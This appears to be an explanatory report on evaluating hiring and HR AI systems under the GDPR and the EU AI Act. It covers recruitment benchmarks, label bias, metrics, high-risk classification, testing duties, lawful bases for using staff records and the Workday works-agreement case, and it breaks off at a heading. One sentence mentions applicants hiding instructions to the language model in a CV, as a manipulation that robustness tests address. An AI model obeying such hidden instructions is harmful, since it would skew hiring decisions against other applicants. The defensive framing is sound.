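# Evaluating AI systems with sensitive employment data: what the law allows, what can be shared, and how private tests can be compared with public benchmarks

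## What an HR evaluation contains and why it is hard to share

Employers, recruitment agencies and job platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to find applicants, sort them and track their staff's skills. To evaluate such a system, someone runs it on examples that already have an answer and counts how often its output matches. The most informative examples are real CVs, career histories, pay records, appraisals and recruiters' decisions. These data describe actual people, so in the European Union two laws affect the test itself. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs the use of information about people, and the AI Act sets duties for AI systems, with heavier ones for many hiring tools.

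### What the systems do

People in the trade call most of this "matching", a word that covers several tasks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, distinguishes between finding vacancies for a job seeker, finding candidates for a recruiter, judging whether a person meets the stated requirements, and predicting whether either side will respond. A system can be good at predicting who will apply but poor at judging who could do the work, so a test of one ability is weak evidence of the other.

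Software also does less visible work around the matching. Firms use different titles for the same job, so some tools map each title to a standard list such as ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of about 3,000 occupations and 14,000 skills. Others pick out the skills in a job advertisement. *WorkRB* (De Lange, Deniz and colleagues, 2026), an open testing toolkit, includes both among its thirteen tasks. Language models have added drafting and analysis. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese recruitment test, has twelve tasks, including writing a job description, interpreting a recruiter's search query, spotting two CVs that belong to one person, and giving a reasoned opinion on whether a candidate fits. AI also conducts interviews. Zhao and Wei describe a field experiment that randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or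 a choice between the two. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire.

Similar tools help manage current employees, for instance by suggesting training or an internal move. Public tests cover little of this work. Neither WorkRB nor EHR-Bench has a task on pay, promotion or appraisal. De Lange and colleagues say career histories and pay records are both undesirable and difficult to share openly.

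### One ranking test, taken apart

Candidate ranking is the easiest task to break into parts. In *PJB*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a ranking test at the recruitment firm CareerInternational. The system being tested receives a complete job description and must rank a collection of CVs with suitable candidates first.

The inputs are the CVs and 297 job descriptions. Wang and colleagues took both from the firm's internal search logs and removed names and contact details. An ordinary employer would take them from its applicant-tracking software or staff database.

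The reference labels are the correct answers the evaluator uses to mark the system. In PJB, a "yes" means the CV shows enough competence and experience for the job, whether or not anyone invited the person to interview. Search programs picked promising pairs of job and CV, one language model filtered them, a second gave a yes or no, and people spot-checked about a fifth of the job descriptions. This produced 2,242 yes labels, on average between seven and eight per job.

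A company with a long hiring record will be tempted to take its labels from that record instead. In the internal data behind EHR-Bench, a CV fits a job if it passed the company's assessment, a recommended candidate is right if the user accepted the recommendation, and two people are similar if both passed the final interview for the same job. Zhao and Wei warn that clicks, applications, interviews and offers each measure something different, because every recorded success depends on earlier steps:

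P(success) = P(shown) × P(acted on, if shown) × P(success, if shown and acted on)

Suppose recruiters open 50 of 100 CVs and invite 10 people. Ninety applicants get no invitation, but recruiters never opened 50 of their CVs. An evaluator who codes all 90 as "unsuitable" is inventing the labels for those 50.

In EHR-Bench, Yang and colleagues tested twelve language models on whether a given person fitted a given job. On 900 pairs labelled from real behaviour on a recruitment platform, the models scored between 52 and 57, where guessing gives 50. On 486 other pairs labelled by experts, they scored between 84 and 95. Of the 422 negative labels in the behavioural set, 207 came from people who had browsed the vacancy and not applied, so those labels do not record an employer's judgement. A simple word-based classifier given only the job text, without the CV, scored about 63. Unlike the language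 models, it was trained on these data, but its score still suggests that the labels hold more information about the vacancy than about the match.

The candidate pool is the set of people the system has to rank. PJB uses all 197,674 CVs for every job. Inside a company, the pool may be everyone in the database or only those who applied. The choice changes the scores a lot, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the pool. In EHR-Bench's retrieval task, a random ordering scores 17 and the best model scores 46 on pools taken from real interactions, compared with 53 and 87 on pools that Yang and colleagues constructed.

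The metric turns an ordering into a number. It is usually the one part that a company takes from the published literature. PJB uses nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places, which rewards suitable people more the higher they stand:

nDCG@10 = [sum of relᵢ / log₂(i + 1) for places i = 1 to 10] ÷ [the same sum for the best possible order]

Here relᵢ is 1 if the person in place i has a yes label and 0 otherwise. If a job has three suitable candidates and the system ranks them first, third and seventh, the upper sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83. The best order would give 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so the score is 0.86. CareerInternational's own model averaged 0.207, and a general-purpose model of the same size averaged 0.059.

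The last part of an HR evaluation is the protocol, the rules for running and scoring it. PJB counts every CV without a yes label as wrong, including those that the search programs never passed to a judge, so a model gets no credit for finding a good candidate the programs missed. EHR-Bench gives a score of zero to any ranking that leaves out a candidate. GLM-5.3 left out candidates on 43 of 361 lists and scored zero on those, however well it had judged the candidates. Companies tend to keep such rules in a script or in the memory of whoever wrote it.

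### The legal vocabulary

Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as an employee's file. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities, interpret "relating to" broadly, to include information that concerns someone through its content, purpose or effect. For example, location data collected to plan taxi routes relate to a driver if they also show when the driver takes a break. By the same reasoning, a model's score for how well an applicant fits a job relates to that applicant.

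Special category data are the personal data that the GDPR protects most strictly, including data on ethnic origin, health, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A sick note and a payslip that shows union dues both contain such data. Sex and age are not special categories.

If an employer replaces names with staff numbers and keeps the key in a separate, secured place, it holds pseudonymised data. These are still personal data in its hands, because it can reverse the step. Data are anonymous when no one can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The statement that 62% of 4,000 applicants passed a first screening would normally qualify. According to the EDPB the answer can differ between holders, so one file may be personal data for the employer and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way of finding out who is in it. (The full legal test belongs with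 decisions about publication.)

Many datasets fall between these terms. Wang and colleagues call the CVs in PJB "de-identified", but they removed the names and kept the education and work histories. The EDPB notes that the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, and tells companies not to use words like "de-identified" while people are still identifiable. PJB comes from China, so European law may not apply to it, but a European employer that took only the same steps could not assume that its CVs were anonymous.

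The GDPR and the AI Act each assign responsibilities by role. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces both definitions as amended. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority.

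When a supermarket chain rents a CV-ranking tool from a software firm, the chain is the controller and the deployer. The firm is the provider of the tool, and also a processor while it ranks applicants on the chain's instructions. A chain that commissions its own tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

Evaluation can change these roles. If the software firm uses the chain's applicant files to compare models for its next product, it is choosing its own purpose and will probably be a controller for that use. A testing agency that follows the chain's instructions is a processor, and the EDPB would judge whether the files are personal data from the chain's point of view. A university that receives coded files and sets its own research question acts independently, and the EDPB would judge whether the files are personal data from the university's point of view.

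### Five things a company might share

"Sharing an evaluation" can mean handing over any of five things, with different legal risks.

| What | In a ranking test | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Job descriptions, CVs and their labels | Identifying applicants or staff |
| Task code | Prompts, scoring scripts, rules for malformed answers | Giving away trade secrets; real examples left in a prompt |
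| Per-item outputs | The ranking, score or written opinion for each test item | Disclosing a judgement about one person, or text from that person's CV |
| Aggregate scores | Average nDCG@10, overall or by group | Exposing individuals in small groups; revealing how well a product works |
| Documentation | Data sources, labelling guide, known weaknesses | Revealing hiring criteria; helping someone re-identify people |

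Yang and colleagues built the public part of EHR-Bench from public and constructed material, and they describe a release that includes its data, scoring tools and per-item results. The per-item results are enough to recompute all 144 model-by-task scores to within about a hundredth of a point. For the internal data, they let only aggregate statistics leave the controlled environment. They also withheld business-specific procedures and the experts' notes on individual items, so the documentation is incomplete too.

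Items in the lower rows of the table may still be unsafe to share. The EDPB points out that there are techniques for recovering information about individuals from aggregates. An aggregate can also reveal such information directly. If a company reports that its system wrongly rejected all three applicants from one depot, their colleagues know what happened to each of them. A less obvious risk is that a description of how a company anonymised its records can help someone reverse the anonymisation.

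### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies tend to give "confidentiality" as a single reason for keeping a test closed. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) names privacy rules and commercial sensitivity as two obstacles to public testing. A third is contamination. If a developer trains a model on the test items, the model may repeat the answers from memory, and its score no longer measures how well it would do on new cases. The AI Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of the system, which hints at this problem, but the definition does not require anyone to keep test items secret.

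A dataset that protects people and business secrets can still end up in a model's training data. Jouanneau and colleagues, who work at the freelance platform Malt, generated 4,019 invented profiles and 200 project briefs from patterns in 660,000 real profiles. The invented people cannot be harmed, and the researchers kept the categories coarse to avoid exposing Malt's business logic. They then published the dataset under an open licence, so any developer can train on it. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, 2026) describes a similar approach for a public matching competition, with synthetic CVs guided by statistics from an internal database. The organisers reviewed even those statistics by hand to avoid leaking data.

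The remedies also differ. A company can waive protection for its own business secrets but not its applicants' rights. A confidentiality agreement may be enough to protect a trade secret, but the EDPB accepts contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures when assessing whether data are anonymous. An auditor can read the test items without causing contamination, as long as the items stay out of training sets. Running a test can itself raise all three concerns, because an employer that sends private CVs to a commercial model over the internet discloses them to someone outside the company.

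These reasons therefore do not apply equally to all five things. For example, privacy rarely justifies withholding a scoring script, and the risk of contamination does not justify withholding an average score.

### What closed and open tests each lose

De Lange and colleagues argue that open benchmarks, unlike proprietary ones, allow independent verification and repeatable audits. When a vendor reports a gain on its own logs, outsiders cannot check the labels, the pool or the protocol, any of which can change a score by tens of points. Zhao and Wei add that even a sound result on private logs is evidence only about that task and does not prove better hiring.

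Publishing real records would expose the people in them, so public tests rely on invented or heavily processed text, which can differ from the original data. Malt's synthetic profiles use a vocabulary of about 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 in a sample of the same size from the live platform, and they are longer and more uniform. They are still useful for training. Jouanneau and colleagues trained one model on synthetic data and another on real data, then tested both on real interactions. The untrained model scored 0.42 on nDCG@10, the model trained on real data scored 0.57, and the model trained on synthetic data scored 0.54, which is 80% of the gain from real data.

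That experiment concerns training, however, and a dataset that is good enough for training can still be too easy as a test. When Yang and colleagues had models assign people to occupations, the models scored 85 to 99 on synthetic CVs and 38 to 45 on public profiles. The public profiles were much shorter (a median of 219 characters against 979), which may explain much of the gap. But an employer whose database holds mostly short profiles would still learn little from the scores on synthetic CVs.

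## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and what testing the AI Act requires

The AI Act's testing duties apply only to high-risk systems, so anyone planning an evaluation has to classify the tool first. Most of the duties fall on the provider, but an employer also needs to know the classification because it determines which test results the provider must share.

### The start date and the state of the guidance

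The duties for employment tools start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and some press reports from August still give the old date. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, which is why the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

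A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. In 2029, a private recruitment agency could therefore be using a ranking tool that never went through the Act's tests. The European Union set no threshold for "significant", so a vendor that replaces the language model inside its product has to judge for itself whether the exemption has ended.

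The main guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow the draft. The cut-off it gives for older products, 2 August 2026, is already out of date.

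### What the provider intends

The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or similar output. A model that estimates who would make a good forklift driver is an AI system, but a script that rejects every application without a forklift licence is probably not, because it applies a rule that a person wrote.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider makes this assessment before the product goes on sale. Human involvement does not take a tool out of the listed uses, so a provider cannot lower the classification just by promising that a recruiter always makes the final decision.

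General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. If the provider presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude hiring, the European Commission would treat hiring as part of the intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters sorting CVs. This broad reading could make many ordinary chatbots high-risk.

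If the provider has properly excluded hiring from an assistant's intended uses, an employer that uses the assistant to score applicants changes its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. HR departments could do this by accident, for instance by trying a chatbot on a few CVs and then continuing to use it.

### Recruitment and staff management

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 4 deals with employment. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems that

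- make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination;
- allocate tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits;
- monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour.

Both points extend to freelancers and platform workers.

The European Commission reads point 4(a) broadly, as covering any tool that appreciably influences who gets the job, for example by drawing up a shortlist or putting some applicants first, even if the tool doesn't make the decision. On this reading, recruitment starts before anyone applies, so a tool that searches professional networks for possible candidates is also covered.

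Whether a system falls under point 4(a) can depend more on who controls it than on what it computes. A system that a job seeker uses to rank vacancies is outside point 4(a) if nobody else sees the ranking, but one that caseworkers at an employment agency use to suggest vacancies to job seekers is covered. Both systems could run the same model and get the same score on a public benchmark, so neither the model's name nor its score can determine a system's risk class.

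Point 4(b) does not cover minor uses such as desk booking or moving a lunch break within a shift. It also does not cover voluntary training with automated feedback as long as only the employee sees the results, but it does once the results count towards promotion.

### Four exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) allows a provider to treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system is meant for one of four limited tasks. The examples come from the draft guidelines.

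- **A narrow procedural task**, such as scheduling interviews or checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register.
- **Improving the result of a completed human activity**, such as polishing the language of a promotion report after the manager has set the ratings.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them**, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
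- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as compiling attendance records for a manager.

Meeting one exception is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is small. The European Commission still wants the exceptions read narrowly, because they are for systems that do not materially influence a decision. It also assesses connected modules together. Software that sorts degrees into standard categories may count as preparation, but if its output feeds a candidate score, it is classified with the scoring system. The same should apply to the title-mapping and skill-extraction tasks common in public benchmarks.

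It is unclear which CV database tools are high-risk. The draft exempts a tool that organises the contents of CVs into a database for recruiters to search. (It describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks.) It does not exempt a tool that searches such databases by the recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. Many search functions list the best matches first, so a database tool with this kind of search is very close to the second tool. Its provider would be safer assuming that it is high-risk.

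None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if no one draws conclusions about them, but predicting how well an applicant would do a job is. Most tools that assess a person against a vacancy therefore do not qualify for an exception, however small their part in the decision.

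A provider that claims an exception must write down its reasons before the product goes on sale, including why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the product in a public EU database, though the amended Act no longer requires the entry to summarise those reasons. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a product to avoid the duties.

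### Three tools worked through

**Writing job descriptions.** A recruiter enters a warehouse supervisor's duties and required qualifications, and a tool turns them into an advertisement. The European Commission accepts that point 4(a) can cover such a tool but exempts it as performing a narrow procedural task. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk if the recruiter enters only "warehouse supervisor, nights" and the tool supplies the qualifications. If the tool adds a university degree, for example, it reduces the pool of candidates before anyone applies. The Commission also treats any version that scores CVs against the description it wrote as high-risk.

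The two high-risk versions seem to miss the exemption for different reasons. The one that sets requirements has too much influence on who can get the job, but it may not process personal data, so profiling is not the reason. The one that scores CVs has too much influence and also profiles applicants. All three versions could use the same language model with different prompts, and a vendor could turn an exempt product into a high-risk one by adding a "suggest requirements" button.

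**Ranking applicants.** The supermarket chain rents a CV-ranking tool. The vendor sells it for comparing applicants with vacancies, so the tool's purpose is recruitment. It evaluates candidates under point 4(a) by producing scores and a "top 5" list. Recruiters can override the list, but they use it as a main input, so the task is neither procedural nor preparatory. Even if an exception applied, profiling would rule it out.

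**Monitoring staff.** Suppose the chain buys software that counts how many items each warehouse worker picks per hour and sends managers a weekly score. Point 4(b) covers systems that "monitor and evaluate", but the European Commission treats the two as alternatives. Monitoring alone is therefore enough to make the software high-risk, whether or not the score affects pay. No exception is available because the software also profiles the workers.

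Point 4(b) does not cover the software if only the worker sees the figures and the design does not push people to work faster. A simpler tool that compiles the hours staff enter and sends managers a monthly report falls under point 4(b) but is exempt because it performs a preparatory task. It would probably lose the exemption if it also flagged frequent absence. The Act bans software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

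### What the provider must test

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains most of the provisions on testing. The table shows who sees the outcome under each provision.

| Provision | What the provider does | Who sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Tests the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Regulators, on request |
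| Article 10 | Uses suitable test data and records how it obtained and prepared them | Regulators, on request; customers may get a description |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Keeps a technical file on the system and its tests | Regulators, on request |
| Article 13 | Writes instructions for use | Deployers, and the public through the EU database |
| Article 15 | Achieves appropriate accuracy and robustness, and declares the accuracy | Deployers and the public, through the instructions |
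| Article 43 | Carries out a conformity assessment | The provider itself; the signed declaration goes into the database |

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The provider of a ranking tool might set a minimum nDCG@10 for the whole test set and another minimum for each type of job. The Act does not specify the figures. Setting them in advance matters because a provider that has already seen the scores could choose thresholds that its system meets.

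Under Article 10, test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and setting the tool is for. The provider must keep track of where the data came from, why they were first collected, how it labelled them and what it assumes they measure. For example, an evaluator who labels all applicants who got no interview as "unsuitable" would have to state that assumption. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 4a allows it to use special category data for this under strict conditions. The rules on test data apply even to systems that involve no trained model.

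Article 10 does not require real records, and providers can meet its standard with a combination of datasets. But a provider that relied only on synthetic CVs, or on a public benchmark from another country, would struggle to show that its test represented the applicants to a Belgian hospital, for example. The most suitable records usually belong to the provider's customers, who need a lawful reason to let anyone test on them.

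Article 15 sets no pass mark for accuracy either. For robustness, it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. A robustness test should catch faults like the incomplete rankings that GLM-5.3 produced in EHR-Bench. An applicant who hides instructions to the language model in a CV would be attempting manipulation.

The technical file under Article 11 holds the fullest account of the tests. Annex IV sets its minimum contents, which include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and signed and dated test reports. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The provider keeps the file for ten years and shows it to regulators on request, but has no general duty to show it to customers.

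Customers get the instructions for use, which must state the system's level of accuracy, the metric used to measure it and any known circumstances that could lower it. Information on the test data, or on how the system performs for particular groups, is required only "when appropriate". An employer that wants results for older applicants, for example, would be wise to ask for them in the contract.

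Providers of employment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems on the European Union's list of areas for outside assessment bodies. The provider of a CV-ranking tool checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the product, so the first outsider to read its test reports may be a regulator investigating a complaint.

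### Missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to make these general duties specific. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Union said it postponed the start date partly because the standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. It also told the European Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time for the new date. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems.

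Without a standard, the provider of a ranking tool has no official EU metric, test size or pass mark, so it has to choose its own and be ready to defend them. Two vendors can both comply and still declare accuracy figures that customers can't compare, for example if one tested on pools of 20 applicants and the other on a database of 200,000.

### What becomes public

The Act requires providers to evaluate their systems and to make some information public, but none of the articles in the table requires them to publish their test items, per-item outputs or test reports.

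Article 15(2) comes closest to requiring public benchmarks. In Osborne Clarke's text, it requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", together with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities, but the benchmarks need not be open. A national measurement institute could keep its test items secret, run vendors' systems on them and publish only the scores, which would fit the wording as well as a downloadable dataset. The duty falls on the Commission, so Article 15(2) does not oblige any provider to take part.

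Some results will become public, though. Annex VIII lists what a provider must enter in the EU database, and for employment systems this includes the instructions for use, which must state the accuracy and the metric. Anyone will therefore be able to look up the headline figures for a registered hiring tool, but they may not learn much from them. For example, "nDCG@10 of 0.86 on internal data" might satisfy a lenient regulator without describing the candidate pool or the source of the labels.

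Companies share more detailed information under private agreements. A firm that supplies a language model for a high-risk hiring product must agree in writing with the product's provider on what information and technical access it will supply. If an employer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

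### Research, pilots and test tools

The AI Act exempts experimental work in two ways. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system before it goes on the market or into service. A software firm that runs a prototype on last year's job applications and then abandons it has no obligations under the Act, although the GDPR still applies to the applications.

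The second exemption can be reconciled with Article 9, which requires testing in that same period, if the duties apply to the product and not to the experiment. A firm can test however it likes, but once it decides to sell the system, it must be able to show that it ran tests that meet Articles 9, 10 and 15. It is therefore worth keeping proper records from the first trial, even before the law requires them.

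Neither exemption covers every kind of test. An employer trying out a product already on sale cannot use Article 2(8), which applies only until the product reaches the market. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions. If a prototype's scores affect who gets an interview, the provider needs a testing plan under Article 60 and can run the trial alone or with an employer. It is less clear what applies when a prototype scores live applications in the background and recruiters never see the output. Such a test affects applicants less than a pilot does, but it is closer to real-world conditions than a test on old files.

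The test itself could also count as a regulated system, although a benchmark usually will not. A set of labelled CVs with a script that calculates nDCG@10 is not an AI system, because it infers nothing. A test that uses a language model as a judge is harder to classify. The model that labelled the CVs in PJB, for example, made much the same judgement as a hiring tool, but its purpose was to help evaluate other models, not to select anyone.

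The draft guidelines give no example of a benchmark. The closest example is a tool that audits past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised CV scores, interview notes and outcomes. The European Commission places this tool under point 4(a) but exempts it under the third exception, because it examines only finished decisions and does not assess identifiable people. The Commission does not exempt a similar tool that checks decisions while recruitment is under way and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

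By analogy, a judge model that works only on old cases is probably either outside point 4 or exempt. The analogy is weaker if the test uses real CVs that still identify people, as most private tasks would. The company would then have to argue that the judge is outside point 4, because no exception would apply if the judge were found to profile applicants. Keeping the judge in-house does not take it outside the Act, which also covers systems that a company builds for its own use. If recruiters start looking up the judge's verdicts on current applicants, the judge becomes a tool for scoring candidates, and the company is its provider.

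## Finding a lawful way to test with real staff and applicant records

The AI Act requires providers to test on suitable data, but it does not give them a general right to use people's records. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to test on real applications or staff files must know why it collected the records, whether testing fits that purpose and which legal basis applies. It must also decide whether the test needs real records, how few will do, how long to keep them, what to tell the people concerned and whether to assess the risks in writing first. The same questions apply to pseudonymised records.

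### Purpose and compatibility

A controller may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The supermarket chain collects job applications to fill vacancies. Using the same applications to test three ranking tools a few months later is a new purpose, unless the chain told applicants about it when they applied.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what to weigh when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one: how closely the two are linked, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. A chain that tests tools for its own hiring has a reasonable case for compatibility, because the two purposes are close and the test doesn't affect anyone's prospects as long as recruiters never see the scores.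 A vendor that copies the chain's applications to improve a product for all its customers has a much weaker case, since the applicants have no relationship with the vendor and would not expect it to have their CVs.

Reusing data for a compatible purpose is not automatically lawful. A recital in the GDPR suggests that such reuse needs no separate legal basis, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (consultation draft, April 2026) tell controllers to check that the original basis also suits the new use. This advice is about research, but it is sensible for ordinary product tests too.

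### Legal basis

Article 6(1) sets out six legal bases, most of which are poorly suited to testing. Consent must be freely given, and workers who depend on their employer may not feel able to refuse. German law requires anyone assessing a worker's consent to consider that dependence. It accepts that consent can be free if the worker gains a legal or economic advantage, or if both sides want the same thing, but a test on old appraisals rarely offers the worker much. The EDPB advises researchers not to rely on consent if they have any doubt about an imbalance of power, and gives unemployed people as one example, a group that would include many job applicants.

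Relying on consent also tends to produce a poor test set. Rejected applicants are freer to refuse than current staff, but those who respond to a company that turned them down are unlikely to be typical. They can also withdraw consent later, and the company must then stop using their records, so the test set may shrink between model comparisons.

The contract basis covers reading an application to fill the job, but it seems unlikely to cover running that application through competing products after someone else has been hired. A provider might instead cite its testing duties under the AI Act as a legal obligation. But those duties do not apply yet, mostly do not bind employers and do not require real records. The legal obligation basis would probably cover only tests that the provider could not do any other way.

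Most private companies have to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. The company needs a genuine interest, such as finding out whether a tool overlooks qualified people. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. People can also object to the use of their data, so the company needs a way to find their records in the test set. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a city council testing a tool on its applicants would normally need a law that gives it a suitable public task.

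### What a works agreement can change

Article 88 of the GDPR allows EU countries to set more specific rules on employment data, either by law or through collective agreements. Collective agreements include works agreements, which in Germany are contracts between an employer and the works council that its staff elect. The rules must contain safeguards for workers' dignity, interests and rights.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this power narrowly. In 2023 it ruled that national clauses do not count as "more specific" if they only repeat the GDPR's general principles, as Fiedler explains in *Germany*, a commentary for the law firm Bird & Bird. Germany's main clause on employment data later failed for a similar reason. According to the court headnotes printed in the law journal Betriebs-Berater (2025), it contains none of the required safeguards, so the GDPR applies directly.

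A works agreement is still useful because it can list the fields a test may use, set an end date and forbid managers to act on the results. It cannot make unnecessary processing lawful. According to the law firm CMS, in *EuGH*, the works council's right to a say over IT systems does not give it a veto over data protection as such.

### The Workday case

A dispute over a software test showed the limits of such agreements. In 2017 a US group planned to introduce Workday, a cloud-based HR system, in all its companies, including a German dental technology company that kept its staff data in SAP software. Between 24 April and 18 May that year, the German company copied data from SAP to a page on the US parent's servers so that the group could load it into Workday.

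According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Vorlagebeschluss (EuGH) vom 22. September 2022* (2022), an order by Germany's Federal Labour Court, one of the workers was a programmer who had been with the firm since 1984 and chaired its works council. The company sent his name and work contact details, but also his salary and bonus, home address, date of birth, marital status, social security number and tax number.

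The works agreement came after the upload, on 3 July 2017. It allowed a provisional test of Workday and banned its use for appraisals, hiring, dismissals and pay. An annex gave a complete list of the data the company could transfer:

- personnel number, surname and first name;
- telephone number, work telephone number and work email address;
- start dates at the company and in the group;
- place of work and name of the company.

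The two sides extended the agreement several times and signed a permanent one in January 2019. The programmer had sued a year earlier. By the end he was asking only for damages, which he put at €3,000. His claim covered the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to the end of March 2019. The company had uploaded the data before that period, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht still considered the company responsible because it had never tried to get the data back or have them deleted, and had kept extending the test.

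The programmer argued that testing with dummy data would have been enough, and that in any case the company had gone beyond the agreed list. The company relied on the agreement and on German employment law, and said he had shown no real damage. The Bundesarbeitsgericht asked the Court of Justice whether a works agreement could replace the GDPR's ordinary conditions, and how closely judges could examine what the parties to that agreement had called necessary.

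On 19 December 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23) that processing under a works agreement must also meet the GDPR's general principles, have a legal basis and comply with the rules on special category data. The court accepted that employers and works councils usually know best what a workplace needs, but held that they may not weaken workers' protection through compromises made for economic or practical reasons. National judges must be able to fully review whether the processing is necessary, and must disregard any clause that breaks the GDPR.

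On 8 May 2025 the Bundesarbeitsgericht decided the German case and found that the company had no need to transfer the extra data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Follow-up decisions*, the damage was the worker's loss of control over those data. The operative part of the judgment, *8 AZR 209/21*, awards him €200 plus interest and makes him pay all the costs of the first round and fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of the two appeals.

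That is a small sum for one person, but a company that uploads its whole staff database could face the same claim from many people. The award concerned only the data outside the agreement, so it did not settle whether the test needed real names and start dates. Bird & Bird's *Germany* asks whether the court missed a chance to make a landmark ruling.

### When invented data would have done

According to the headnotes in Betriebs-Berater, the Bundesarbeitsgericht accepts that a company can sometimes rely on legitimate interests to test with real data, but only if dummy data cannot serve the test's purpose. If a works agreement has a complete list of data for the test, a court will not normally accept that any other data was necessary, because the company helped to write the list.

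Invented data would have been enough for much of the Workday test. A tester can use a made-up employee to check whether a birth date ends up in the right field or whether a manager abroad can open a file they shouldn't see. Made-up employees can even work better than real ones, because the tester can invent awkward cases. Real data are harder to replace when the aim is to find faults in the records themselves, such as old contracts that fit none of the new system's categories. Even then, the company could have checked many of those records on its own servers.

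Measuring a model differs from filling an HR system because the content of the records affects the result. The gap between synthetic CVs and public profiles in EHR-Bench suggests that a company that relied only on invented CVs could badly misjudge how a tool would perform on its own applicants. The argument for using real records is therefore stronger than in the Workday case, at least for the final measurement. But it does not justify using them to debug a scoring script, adjust a prompt or check whether a model returns a complete ranking.

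A company can gather its own evidence on whether it needs to test with real records. It could run the tools it is considering on invented CVs written for its vacancies, then on a small sample of real ones. If the tools rank in the same order with similar gaps between their scores, the company has little reason to use more real records, but if the results differ, it has a documented reason to continue. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, so claiming that real data are more realistic is unlikely to be enough without such evidence.

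The two judgments also differ in legal force. The Court of Justice's reading of Article 88 applies throughout the EU. The dummy-data test comes from a German court applying a rule common to all EU countries, so courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Neither court dealt with a model evaluation. Running an evaluation on the employer's own servers helps the employer because it exposes records to fewer people than a transfer to a foreign parent does. But the evaluation also produces a new assessment of each person, and if the employer sends the items to a hosted model, another company receives them.

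### How many records, for how long

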